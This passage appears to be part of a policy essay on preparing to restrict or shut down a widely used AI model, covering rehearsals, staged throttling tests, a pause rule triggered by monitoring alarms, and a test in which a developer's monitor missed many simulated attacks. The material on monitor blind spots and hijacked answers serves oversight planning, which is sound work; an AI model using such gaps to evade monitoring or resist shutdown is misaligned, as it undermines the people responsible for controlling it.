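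Governments later ran exercises of this kind. In October 2014, senior American and British officials met in Washington to rehearse the failure of a large international bank. But a rehearsal among experts may not change the final decision if ministers see little of it, as with the unused plan for Credit Suisse. An AI exercise should therefore include the person who would sign the order and have them choose, with incomplete information, between a restriction and a full shutdown. It should also test the legal steps, including how long a court order takes.

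A brief real outage can reveal dependencies that nobody knows about, which exercises on paper can't do. Google's engineers described in 2016 how they did this with Chubby, an internal system that many of the company's services used to coordinate their work. Chubby failed so rarely that other teams had built services that couldn't run without it. If it had been unusually reliable in a quarter, the engineers briefly took it down on purpose. Teams with an unsafe dependency then found out while the outage was small and the engineers could end it.

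An AI developer could introduce such tests in stages. It might slow the model by a tenth for an hour, then by half, and later turn it off for ten minutes at a quiet time, after warning hospitals and other critical users. Each stage would show which users needed help before the next one. The developer would learn less about damage that builds up slowly, such as Delta's backlog after the CrowdStrike failure. A successful ten-minute test could also create false confidence that a week-long shutdown would go equally well.

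Throttling in stages is riskier in a real emergency. In the emergency that O'Brien and colleagues imagined, the share of hijacked answers doubled in an hour. At that rate, the share would quadruple during two hours of ineffective partial measures. Officials should decide beforehand which signs would make them skip the early stages.

OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for its own AI agents. Axios reports that when the company's monitoring system raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff therefore know in advance what to do if they are still unsure. The rule is easy to justify because pausing one agent causes little disruption. For a model that thousands of organisations use, a safer default might be to restrict it and stop accepting new users, and to require more evidence for a full shutdown.

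A rule triggered by an alarm also depends on how well the monitoring detects problems. Anthropic tested its own monitoring system with 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The system caught 8 of them every time and never caught 20 others.
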